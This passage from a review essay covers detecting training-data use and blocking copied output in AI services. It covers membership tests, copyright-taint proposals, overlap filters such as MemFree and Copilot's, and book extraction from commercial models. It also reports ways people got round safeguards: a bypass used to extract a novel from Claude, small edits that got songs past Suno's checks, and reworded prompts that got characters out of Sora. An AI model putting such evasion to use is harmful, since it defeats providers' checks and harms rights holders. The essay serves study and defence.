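Agreement across languages is at best a partial signal. Mistral gained the most on the exam, but its agreement rose only from 24% to 31%. Gemma scored at most 28% on the exam, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so much of its agreement was probably on wrong answers. A model that has only learned to answer consistently in several languages would also show high agreement. The researchers present the measure as a diagnostic, not as proof of training on particular questions.

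The researchers point out that models given more Arabic questions also received more training overall, which could account for part of the gain. On a reading test that supplies the passage with each question, the results were mixed, and Mistral's score fell from 0.30 to 0.11.

### What a positive result proves

A test can also flag a text that the developer never used. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied news articles published in slightly different versions on several websites. They trained 128 copies of a model, varying which articles were in each copy's training data, and set a threshold that should have wrongly flagged 1% of the articles left out. When the training data contained a near-copy of a left-out article, the test flagged that article 99.7% of the time. For articles without near-copies, the rate of false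 flags stayed close to 1%.

Write a for the false-positive rate on ordinary unseen texts, b for the rate on unseen texts with a near-copy in the training data, and π for the share of unseen texts that have one. The overall rate is then

(1 − π) · a + π · b

If one unseen article in ten has a near-copy in the training data, the false-positive rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 99.7%, or about 10.9%, more than ten times the intended 1%. Even after the researchers removed near-duplicates with a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.8 from the training data, the remaining near-copies caused false flags for 92% to 99% of unseen articles, at a threshold meant to allow 5%.

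Paraphrases with few words in common had far less effect, with 10% of unseen texts falsely flagged at the same threshold. The tests therefore respond strongly to innocent republication and only weakly to thorough rewriting.

For a newspaper, this kind of false positive may not matter much. If the model trained on another site's copy of its article, it still trained on the newspaper's work. But if two reporters quoted the same press release, a flag on one article may show only that the model saw the other. Liu and colleagues recommend that auditors report exposure to a family of similar texts, which they could detect reliably, and give no verdict on a particular text unless they can rule out near-copies.

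### The copyright argument

In the United States, a copyright plaintiff must show that the defendant had access to the original and that the new work is substantially similar to its protected expression. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros*, argue that synthetic data removes the evidence for both. Suppose a company trains a model on novels, filters out any output that obviously copies them, and trains a second model on the rest. A third model is then trained on the second model's output. A novelist who sues over the third model has no similar passage to show, and would have to trace the novel through several rounds of generated text using records that only the developers hold.

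Mukherjee and Chang propose borrowing the US criminal procedure rule that excludes evidence derived from an illegal search. Once a court had ruled that a model's training infringed copyright, it would presume that any other model derived mainly from that model's outputs or weights was tainted too. Developers could rebut the presumption by proving that their training data came from an independent, lawful source, or that they had removed the infringing influence, for example by retraining. A similar rule in US patent law, for secret manufacturing processes, can require an accused manufacturer to prove that it used a different process.

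The presumption needs a ruling against the first model, and such rulings may be rare. Mukherjee and Chang's example is a 2025 decision against ROSS Intelligence, which trained a legal search tool on summaries from its competitor Westlaw. The Rio Times reports in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) that an appeals court agreed in September that this was not fair use, but distinguished the tool from generative AI. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a judge ruled in 2025 that training on books was fair use but that this did not excuse the company's library of pirated copies. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion, and a settlement contains no finding of infringement to base the presumption on.

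Copyright, however, protects an author's expression, not facts or ideas. If a rewritten news report keeps only the events, it may contain nothing that belongs to the newspaper, and a model trained only on the rewritten report may owe the newspaper nothing. On this view, the later model never took any protected expression, so the rewriting did not hide evidence of infringement. US courts have also allowed companies to copy entire programs as an intermediate step towards products that did not infringe. Law professor Mark Lemley warned in 2017 that a strict taint rule could penalise valuable products of this kind.

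Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge that copyright law has no such rule. They reply that their proposed rule would not protect an author's style, would apply only after a court had found infringement, and would let developers rebut it. But the rule would still make a developer liable when nobody can show any similarity, which is what the objection is about.

The objection is stronger for news and reference works than for fiction. In 1998 an appeals court held that a book of trivia questions about the television series *Seinfeld* infringed copyright because it took characters, dialogue and plot details. A paraphrase that follows a novel scene by scene could infringe for similar reasons. A developer must also copy the original to rewrite it, and that copy needs a licence or a defence such as fair use, however different the final text is.

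This disagreement also affects what a good test should detect. Ertan and colleagues want tests that still work after any rewriting that preserves meaning. Such tests suit benchmark owners, because a paraphrased question still gives away the answer. But copyright does not protect meaning alone, and a test that detected meaning would also flag a model that had learned the same facts from someone else's book.

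### What training records can show

Training records can show which files a developer used, where it got them, and which model generated each synthetic text. Ertan and colleagues point out that the court in *Bartz* relied on documents and Anthropic's admissions, not on tests of its model. The documents showed that the company had obtained books from pirate libraries. No test of a model could have revealed this, since a pirated copy contains the same words as a purchased one.

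The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The summary may be a narrative that lists the main sources, and it need not name individual works. An author can learn from it that a developer used a certain collection of books, which is a reason to ask a court for more information. Mukherjee and Chang add that the plaintiff still has the burden of tracing a work through the later models.

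Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts order developers to hand over licences, a list of all datasets with cryptographic hashes, and a record of which model came from which. To protect trade secrets, only the other side's outside lawyers and experts would see these documents. If the documents did not settle the matter, a neutral expert could examine the model itself, using Yin and colleagues' method if the court granted access to the weights. Mukherjee and Chang would accept the results of membership tests only as supporting evidence, because of the tests' known error rates.

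The hashes would let an auditor check that a dataset hasn't changed since the developer recorded it, but they wouldn't help an author find a rewritten work, because exact hashes match only identical files. Finding one requires the training texts themselves, or a log that pairs each source with its rewritten version. With the texts, an auditor could use the retrieve-then-judge search that Spiesberger and colleagues ran on Olmo 3's published training data, and find paraphrases and translations that barely affect the model's loss on the original.

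All of this requires developers to keep records. US courts can penalise a company for destroying evidence once a lawsuit is foreseeable, but that does little when the training process never produced the evidence. Developers also train on synthetic text that other organisations generated, and those organisations hold any record of its sources.

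## Matching filters on what AI services accept and produce

A developer that has trained a model on protected works can still try to stop it from repeating them by comparing its answers with an index of known works before users see them. Some services also check the files that users upload. People disguise uploads to AI services as they do on other platforms, but the model itself often alters what it copies, even when nobody is trying to evade the filter.

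### Blocking long overlaps

The simplest output filter indexes every run of n tokens in the training data and checks each new answer against the index. It can check the finished answer, discard it if it contains a match and let the model try again. But a model that has memorised a passage well will produce the same passage each time, and the user gets nothing. *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter called MemFree that works token by token instead. If the next token would complete a run in the index, MemFree removes that token from the candidates and the model picks another.

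The software must do this lookup for every token, so the index has to be small and fast. MemFree uses a Bloom filter, which is a row of m bits that all start at 0. For each run in the index, k hash functions each choose one position in the row and set it to 1. To look up a run, the software checks its k positions. A single 0 proves that the run is not in the index. If all of them are 1, the run is probably there, but other runs may have set the same bits. With N runs stored, the chance of that error is about

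(1 − e^(−kN/m))^k

With ten bits per run and seven hash functions, the filter's false-positive rate is 0.8%. The filter never misses a listed run, and a false positive only makes the model output a different word. For an 800-gigabyte training collection, an index of the repeated ten-token runs took up 1.6 gigabytes, and an index of all ten-token runs would have taken 40.5 gigabytes.

### GitHub Copilot's filter

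GitHub's Copilot suggests code as programmers type. A GitHub researcher searched the suggestions it made to the company's own testers for overlaps with its training code (GitHub, 2021). The search flagged 473 cases, of which 185 were distinct. The researcher judged 41 of these to be real recitations, or about one for every ten weeks that a programmer used the tool.

In June 2022 GitHub began letting users block any suggestion with 150 or more characters that matched public code, ignoring spaces and line breaks. It soon described blocking as too blunt for some uses. GitHub's *Preview* (2022) gives the example of a line that appears word for word in thousands of files because it is the conventional way to start a certain kind of program.

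GitHub Copilot compares each suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters in all, with an index of the public repositories on GitHub. GitHub gives the search 10 to 20 milliseconds to cover billions of files. Typically, fewer than 1% of suggestions match. Users can now choose to block matches or to see them with a link to the source and its licence.

GitHub's documentation lists several gaps in the filter. The company refreshes the index every few months, so the filter can miss recent code. The index does not cover private repositories or code hosted outside GitHub. When users have allowed matches, Copilot looks for a source only if they accept a suggestion unchanged.

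Copilot also has a coding agent, which works on a task in the background and writes whole changes to a program. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026), the block setting does not apply to the agent. If its code matches a public repository, the session log highlights the match but the code stays, so it is up to the customer to read the log and act.

GitHub promises to cover business customers' legal costs if somebody sues over copied code, and it extends this promise to matches that customers allow, provided they comply with the licences shown. Like the revenue option in Content ID, this gives customers a financial reason to deal with a match openly instead of hiding it.

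### Copies that the model alters itself

Ippolito and colleagues tested Copilot with the block option on. The filter stopped a famous piece of code when they asked for it in the ordinary way. When the request implied a slightly different style, Copilot produced the same code in that style and the filter let it through.

Copilot's output also got past its filter when the researchers had not asked it to change the text. They gave it the beginnings of texts that appear many times on the internet, and it continued them nearly word for word, with different capital letters, small errors or different spacing. GitHub said its filter ignored spacing, so the different spacing should not have mattered. The researchers suspected the model had replaced tabs with spaces.

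They then measured how many memorised passages an exact-match test misses. They used BLEU, which scores the overlap between two texts from 0 to 1, and counted a passage as memorised if it scored above 0.75 against the original. In the worst case, this found twice as many memorised passages as looking for exact copies. They chose the 0.75 threshold by looking at examples and warn that it may count too many passages or too few.

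MemFree had the same weakness. The researchers tested it on open models with up to six billion parameters, using an index of ten-token runs. It made the models' answers much less similar to the originals, but some remained close copies in which only about one token in ten had changed. Each time the filter rejects a token, the model takes its next most likely choice, which may be the same word with a capital letter or "&" for "and". The model still gives high probability to the rest of the memorised text, so its output can stay close to the original even though the filter blocks exact matches at every step.

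A smaller n would catch more of these near-copies but would also block ordinary phrases. Ippolito and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from plagiarism detection, which has long looked for inexact matches. They also expect a "cat-and-mouse game", because nobody can list in advance every style a model might use to restate a text.

### How much current models copy

Ippolito and colleagues gave the models passages that the models had probably memorised, so their results show what a filter can miss but not how often models copy in ordinary use. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) looked at answers to harmless everyday requests. In the most extreme cases, nearly all of an answer matched text on the web, often pieced together from several sources. Even with all of those sources in its index, a filter could find no long overlap with any of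 them.

Some commercial models can reproduce most of a book. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025 by asking them to continue a book from its opening. For the first Harry Potter novel, Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of the text and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%, without the researchers bypassing either model's safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% after they bypassed its safeguards. GPT-4.1 reproduced 4.0% and refused to continue after the first chapter.

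These percentages are conservative because they include only long stretches of nearly unchanged text. But the novel is an extreme case. The researchers tested eleven books still in copyright, and most of their experiments recovered 10% or less. They chose mainly books that an open model was already known to have memorised.

An overlap filter should easily find copies this long and exact. Either no such filter was running on the two services that complied, or the novel was not in its index. The researchers notified the four companies on 9 September 2025, and their procedure still worked on some of the systems three months later.

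Researchers disagree about how long a match must be to count as evidence of memorisation. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) counted every matching run of five or more words and reported that commercial models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books after further training on other books. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, calls that measurement invalid. The usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words, because a good model will produce short phrases such as "two cups on the table" whether or not it has seen the book.

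Cooper also objects that the study generated about 100 times as much text as each book contains and counted a word as covered if any of this text matched it. Another of Cooper's objections is that the prompts contained plot summaries that kept some of the books' phrases. The study removed matching runs of five words that appeared in the prompt, but it did not run control experiments to show how many matches remain by accident, such as repeating the procedure with a book that the models cannot have seen.

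Cooper accepts that the study's longest matches, some of them hundreds of words long, are real reproduction, and thinks further training could plausibly uncover much more. The dispute is therefore about the headline percentage, not whether the models memorised parts of the books. It matters in practice because people preparing copyright lawsuits have asked Cooper whether they can cite the study.

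Filter designers must also choose a minimum match length. With a minimum of 50 tokens, nearly every match is a copy, but a user can receive a whole verse of a song without triggering the filter. Microsoft's 11-word limit for lyrics will catch that verse, but also some lines that nobody copied.

### Training models to copy less

Developers can also train a model so that it is less likely to produce copies in the first place. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025), in *ParaPO*, did this by teaching models to prefer paraphrases. They gave a model the beginnings of a million web documents and kept the 16,000 passages that it continued most exactly. Another model paraphrased each passage. They then trained the first model on the pairs with this loss:

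loss = −log σ( β · [ log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − log(π(x)/π₀(x)) ] )

Here x is the memorised passage, y is its paraphrase, π is the probability the model now gives a text, π₀ is the probability it gave before this training, β is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). At the start the two ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If β = 0.1 and training makes each of the paraphrase's 96 tokens about 10% more likely and each of the original's 96 tokens about 10% less likely, the loss falls to about 0.14. Small changes per token are enough because they multiply over the whole passage.

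The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, an open base model, and Tulu 3 8B, an assistant built from it. The web and book columns give the percentage of passages for which the model's continuation contained more than half of the original's wording in the same order. The creative column gives the percentage of 11-token runs in the model's stories, poems and speeches that also occur in a large collection of web text and books. The last column gives the percentage of famous texts that the model could quote on request, by the same standard as the web and book columns.

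| Model | Web | Books | Creative writing | Famous quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.4 | 15.6 | 17.3 | 26.5 |
| After unlearning the books | 28.3 | 0.0 | 17.7 | 17.0 |
| After ParaPO | 21.6 | 1.6 | 12.9 | 1.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 19.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 28.0 |
| After ParaPO with a switch, copying off | 7.6 | 0.6 | 6.3 | 10.5 |
| After ParaPO with a switch, copying on | 16.1 | 0.4 | 8.6 | 27.5 |

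Unlearning, which trains a model to forget particular texts, stopped the copying of books but did little to reduce other copying. ParaPO reduced all three kinds of copying, although its training passages came only from the web. It also nearly destroyed the model's ability to quote. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a version that takes an instruction allowing or forbidding copying. This version could still quote when copying was allowed, so the memorised text was still in the model. When copying was forbidden, Tulu's score on an instruction-following test fell from 32.8 to 23.9.

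The ordinary training that turned Llama into an assistant had already cut its copying of books from about 16% to 1.2%. But the production models that Ahmed and colleagues tested had received such training too, and three of the four still reproduced most of a novel, one of them only after the researchers bypassed its safeguards. The tests also differ, since Chen and colleagues asked for only 50 tokens at a time.

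ParaPO's scores measure wording, so retelling a memorised article in other words counts as a success, and an overlap filter will also miss it. Whether this solves the problem depends on the reason for filtering. Paraphrasing may remove an author's expression from the output, but a private fact about somebody or the answer to a test question will still be there.

Other methods work while the model is writing. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) compares several, including instructions not to copy, MemFree, and a method that combines two models trained on separate parts of the protected works. *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (2025) presents BloomScrub, which uses a Bloom filter to find long quotations and rewrites them. It has trouble with names, which cannot be reworded, and its developers say that copying by paraphrase remains an open problem. In *SCOPE*, Zhang, Hu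 and Wan (2025) try to avoid matching by finding patterns of activity inside the model that are associated with copyrighted text and suppressing them as it writes. This could in principle cover paraphrases, which they say filters on wording may miss.

### Suno and the songs it missed

Suno, whose AI turns descriptions and sound clips into songs, is a direct test of whether matching technology from the older platforms works inside an AI service. Suno lets users upload recordings as a starting point, and in October 2024 it announced that Audible Magic would check them, according to Creative Industries News' *Suno partners with Audible Magic to prevent unauthorised user uploads* (2024). Audible Magic already checked uploads for many sites where people post videos and music.

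In April 2026 the technology magazine The Verge tested the check. Its reporter, Terrence O'Brien, used songs including one by Beyoncé and one by Black Sabbath, according to We Rave You's *Journalist exposes how easy it is to bypass Suno’s copyright safeguards*. Simple edits in free audio software, such as changing the speed, often got known songs accepted. Suno then produced instrumental versions that sounded confusingly like the originals, according to heise's *Suno*. The lyrics check blocked unchanged lyrics but often accepted them after small spelling changes. Some songs by less well-known artists passed with no changes at all.

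The test exposed three failures. Edited hits passed because the edits moved them outside the matching threshold. Audible Magic sells a separate service for larger speed changes, but Suno's *Ensuring Content Integrity*, which announced the partnership, doesn't specify which services Suno uses. Unaltered songs probably passed because they were missing from the reference set, so a more tolerant fingerprint would not have caught them. Suno also apparently checked music only when users uploaded it, so it never compared the exported track with the original.

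Because Suno has no export check, disguising a song has less of a downside there than on YouTube. In the 2019 attack on Content ID, the changes that worked were large enough to spoil the song for listeners. At Suno, the upload is only raw material for a new recording, and the listener hears that recording, which need not carry the damage.

A missed copy is also harder to discover on a service like Suno. On YouTube, copyright holders can find and report a copy that the filter missed, and YouTube can then block re-uploads. An upload to Suno is visible only to the user and the company. Copyright holders can see at most the finished track, and only if somebody publishes it.

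O'Brien's test covered a few songs and gives no success rate, but academic work supports its result for lyrics. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Roh and colleagues that rewriting lyrics with similar-sounding words got past the filters of both commercial and open song generators. The models had linked memorised songs to the sounds of the words, so lyrics with changed spelling could still lead them to reproduce a song. The tutorial recommends checking output with models that compare melodies. Few developers of music models measure how much their systems memorise.

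Suno has announced several changes since the test:

- In June its product chief, Jack Brody, said that it screens content with Audible Magic, Musixmatch and ACRCloud, as Wieduwilt (2026), in *Suno's product chief details its AI safeguards*, reports. ACRCloud is the firm whose tool for altered recordings SoundOn uses.
- In August Musixmatch named Suno as the first customer for Sentinel, which looks for protected lyrics and compositions as well as recordings (Interspace Music's *Suno Becomes First Customer for Musixmatch’s Sentinel Copyright Detection*).
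- The same month its chief executive promised limits on downloads, to make mass distribution of generated songs harder, along with watermarks and fingerprints for Suno's own output (Shulman (2026), in *How We're Building the Future of Music Responsibly*).

Shulman does not mention The Verge's test in the post, and none of these announcements includes a detection rate. Composition matching should help detect re-recorded and altered songs, but not songs by independent artists who are also missing from Musixmatch's database.

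In September Suno released new models trained on licensed recordings from Warner Music and on its users' data, and said it would retire the old ones. Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) reports that the agreements share revenue with rights holders, and that some artists will let fans remix their songs on Suno. Rights holders had earlier been much stricter with AI tools than with fan videos. Water & Music's *How music AI content and copyright detection actually works* describes a "default block" stance, under which users could not upload any copyrighted recording. Licensed remixing again lets rights holders earn revenue from reuse, which made Content ID attractive to them, but only if they have signed an agreement. Universal and Sony were still suing Suno in June.

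### Characters in generated images and video

Image and video generators can draw a cartoon character in a pose and setting that no reference image contains, so a perceptual hash of the whole picture will not match.

OpenAI released Sora 2, a video generator with its own app, on 30 September 2025. Within days users had filled the app with well-known characters such as SpongeBob and Pikachu. On 3 October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised rights holders more control over the use of their characters, and the service began to refuse many requests for such characters because of similarity to third-party content. That autumn the technology news site 404 Media reported that users were still getting recognisable characters by rewording their requests.

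Filtering prompts against a list of names is a weak way to block copyrighted content. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that image and video models would draw some famous characters from a couple of generic words, without the name. Rewriting users' prompts to remove names, as some services do, was not enough by itself, but it worked better when the researchers also told the model what to avoid. Suno removes artists' names from prompts in much the same way. A filter on names does not check the picture or song that the model produces.

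### What an instant answer gives away

AI services usually respond within seconds, and a refusal tells the user that the filter matched. The user can change something and ask again. If each attempt has a chance q of getting through, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a filter stops 99% of attempts, a user has a 63% chance of getting at least one through in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300. These figures assume that the attempts are independent, but users learn from each refusal, so the true chances may be higher. Generators also give a different result each time, even for an identical request, so a user gets a new variant with every click, whereas a YouTube uploader has to make each new variant of a copy.

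Hiding or delaying a filter's result also creates problems for honest users. They need to know why a service refused them, especially if the match was false, and a programmer can't wait an hour for a code suggestion. A provider can instead look for runs of similar requests from one account, as upload platforms can. AI providers are well placed to do this, because users normally need an account and every attempt passes through the provider's servers. Providers of open models lack this advantage, because anybody can run those models without a filter.

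### Matching against a provider's own outputs

A provider can also use its own past outputs as the filter's reference set. Someone who wants to know whether a model wrote a text submits it, and the provider searches its records for an answer with the same meaning.

In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023), Krishna, Song and colleagues proposed detecting AI-written text by searching a store of a model's past outputs. They built a model that rewrites whole paragraphs and ran AI-written text through it. This reduced the share of AI text found by DetectGPT, a well-known detector, from 70.3% to 4.6%, at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of human writing. They then stored 15 million outputs of a language model and searched them for the closest match in meaning to each paraphrased text. At the same false-match rate, this found between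 80% and 97% of the paraphrases.

The search survives paraphrase better than style detectors do because it matches meaning, which the evader wants to keep. Style detectors look for statistical traces in word choice, which a student can change without losing anything. To escape the search, the student must move the essay's meaning away from that of the stored answer. The search also doesn't get harder as models learn to write more like people, and it returns the stored text, which an accused student and a teacher can compare with the essay. It has the same kinds of limits as other filters, though. Short answers give it little to match, and Sadasivan and colleagues reported, also in 2023, that paraphrasing a text several times in a row greatly reduced detection.

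The size of a real provider's records is a harder problem. Suppose a service produces a billion answers a day and stores about three kilobytes for each, counting the text and its embedding. That is about 1.1 petabytes a year, which a large company can afford to store. False matches are more troublesome because they grow with the reference set. After a year the records would hold 365 billion answers, about 24,000 times as many as in the experiment. To keep the share of human texts with a false match at 1%, the chance that two unrelated texts match would have to be about one in 36 trillion. Thousands of students ask about the same novel every term, and many honest essays on it will resemble some stored answer. The provider could make the reference set much smaller by searching only answers from the weeks before a deadline.

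Privacy is another limitation. For the search to work, the provider must keep what its users received, including medical and legal advice, and the search can't find any answer that the provider deletes at a user's request. Storing only embeddings protects users less than it seems to. Morris and colleagues showed in 2023 that software can often reconstruct short texts exactly from their embeddings. A public search service might also reveal that someone had asked a model about a particular matter.

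Each provider holds only its own outputs, so a teacher would have to ask all of them, and no provider has records from open models run on private computers. Companies also have little commercial reason to help others identify their customers' work. Identification across companies has gone further in music, perhaps because a third party already works with them. Audible Magic fingerprints the tracks generated by Udio, a competitor of Suno, so a platform that already uses Audible Magic could recognise a Udio track without asking Udio. Fingerprints of generated recordings can also be aligned in time, so false matches should be far rarer than for essays.

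Students could also evade such a search if anyone can submit a text and learn at once whether it matches, because they could keep paraphrasing until it no longer does. To prevent this, a provider could restrict the service to schools and publishers and limit how many texts each may submit, but students could then check an accusation only through the institution that made it.
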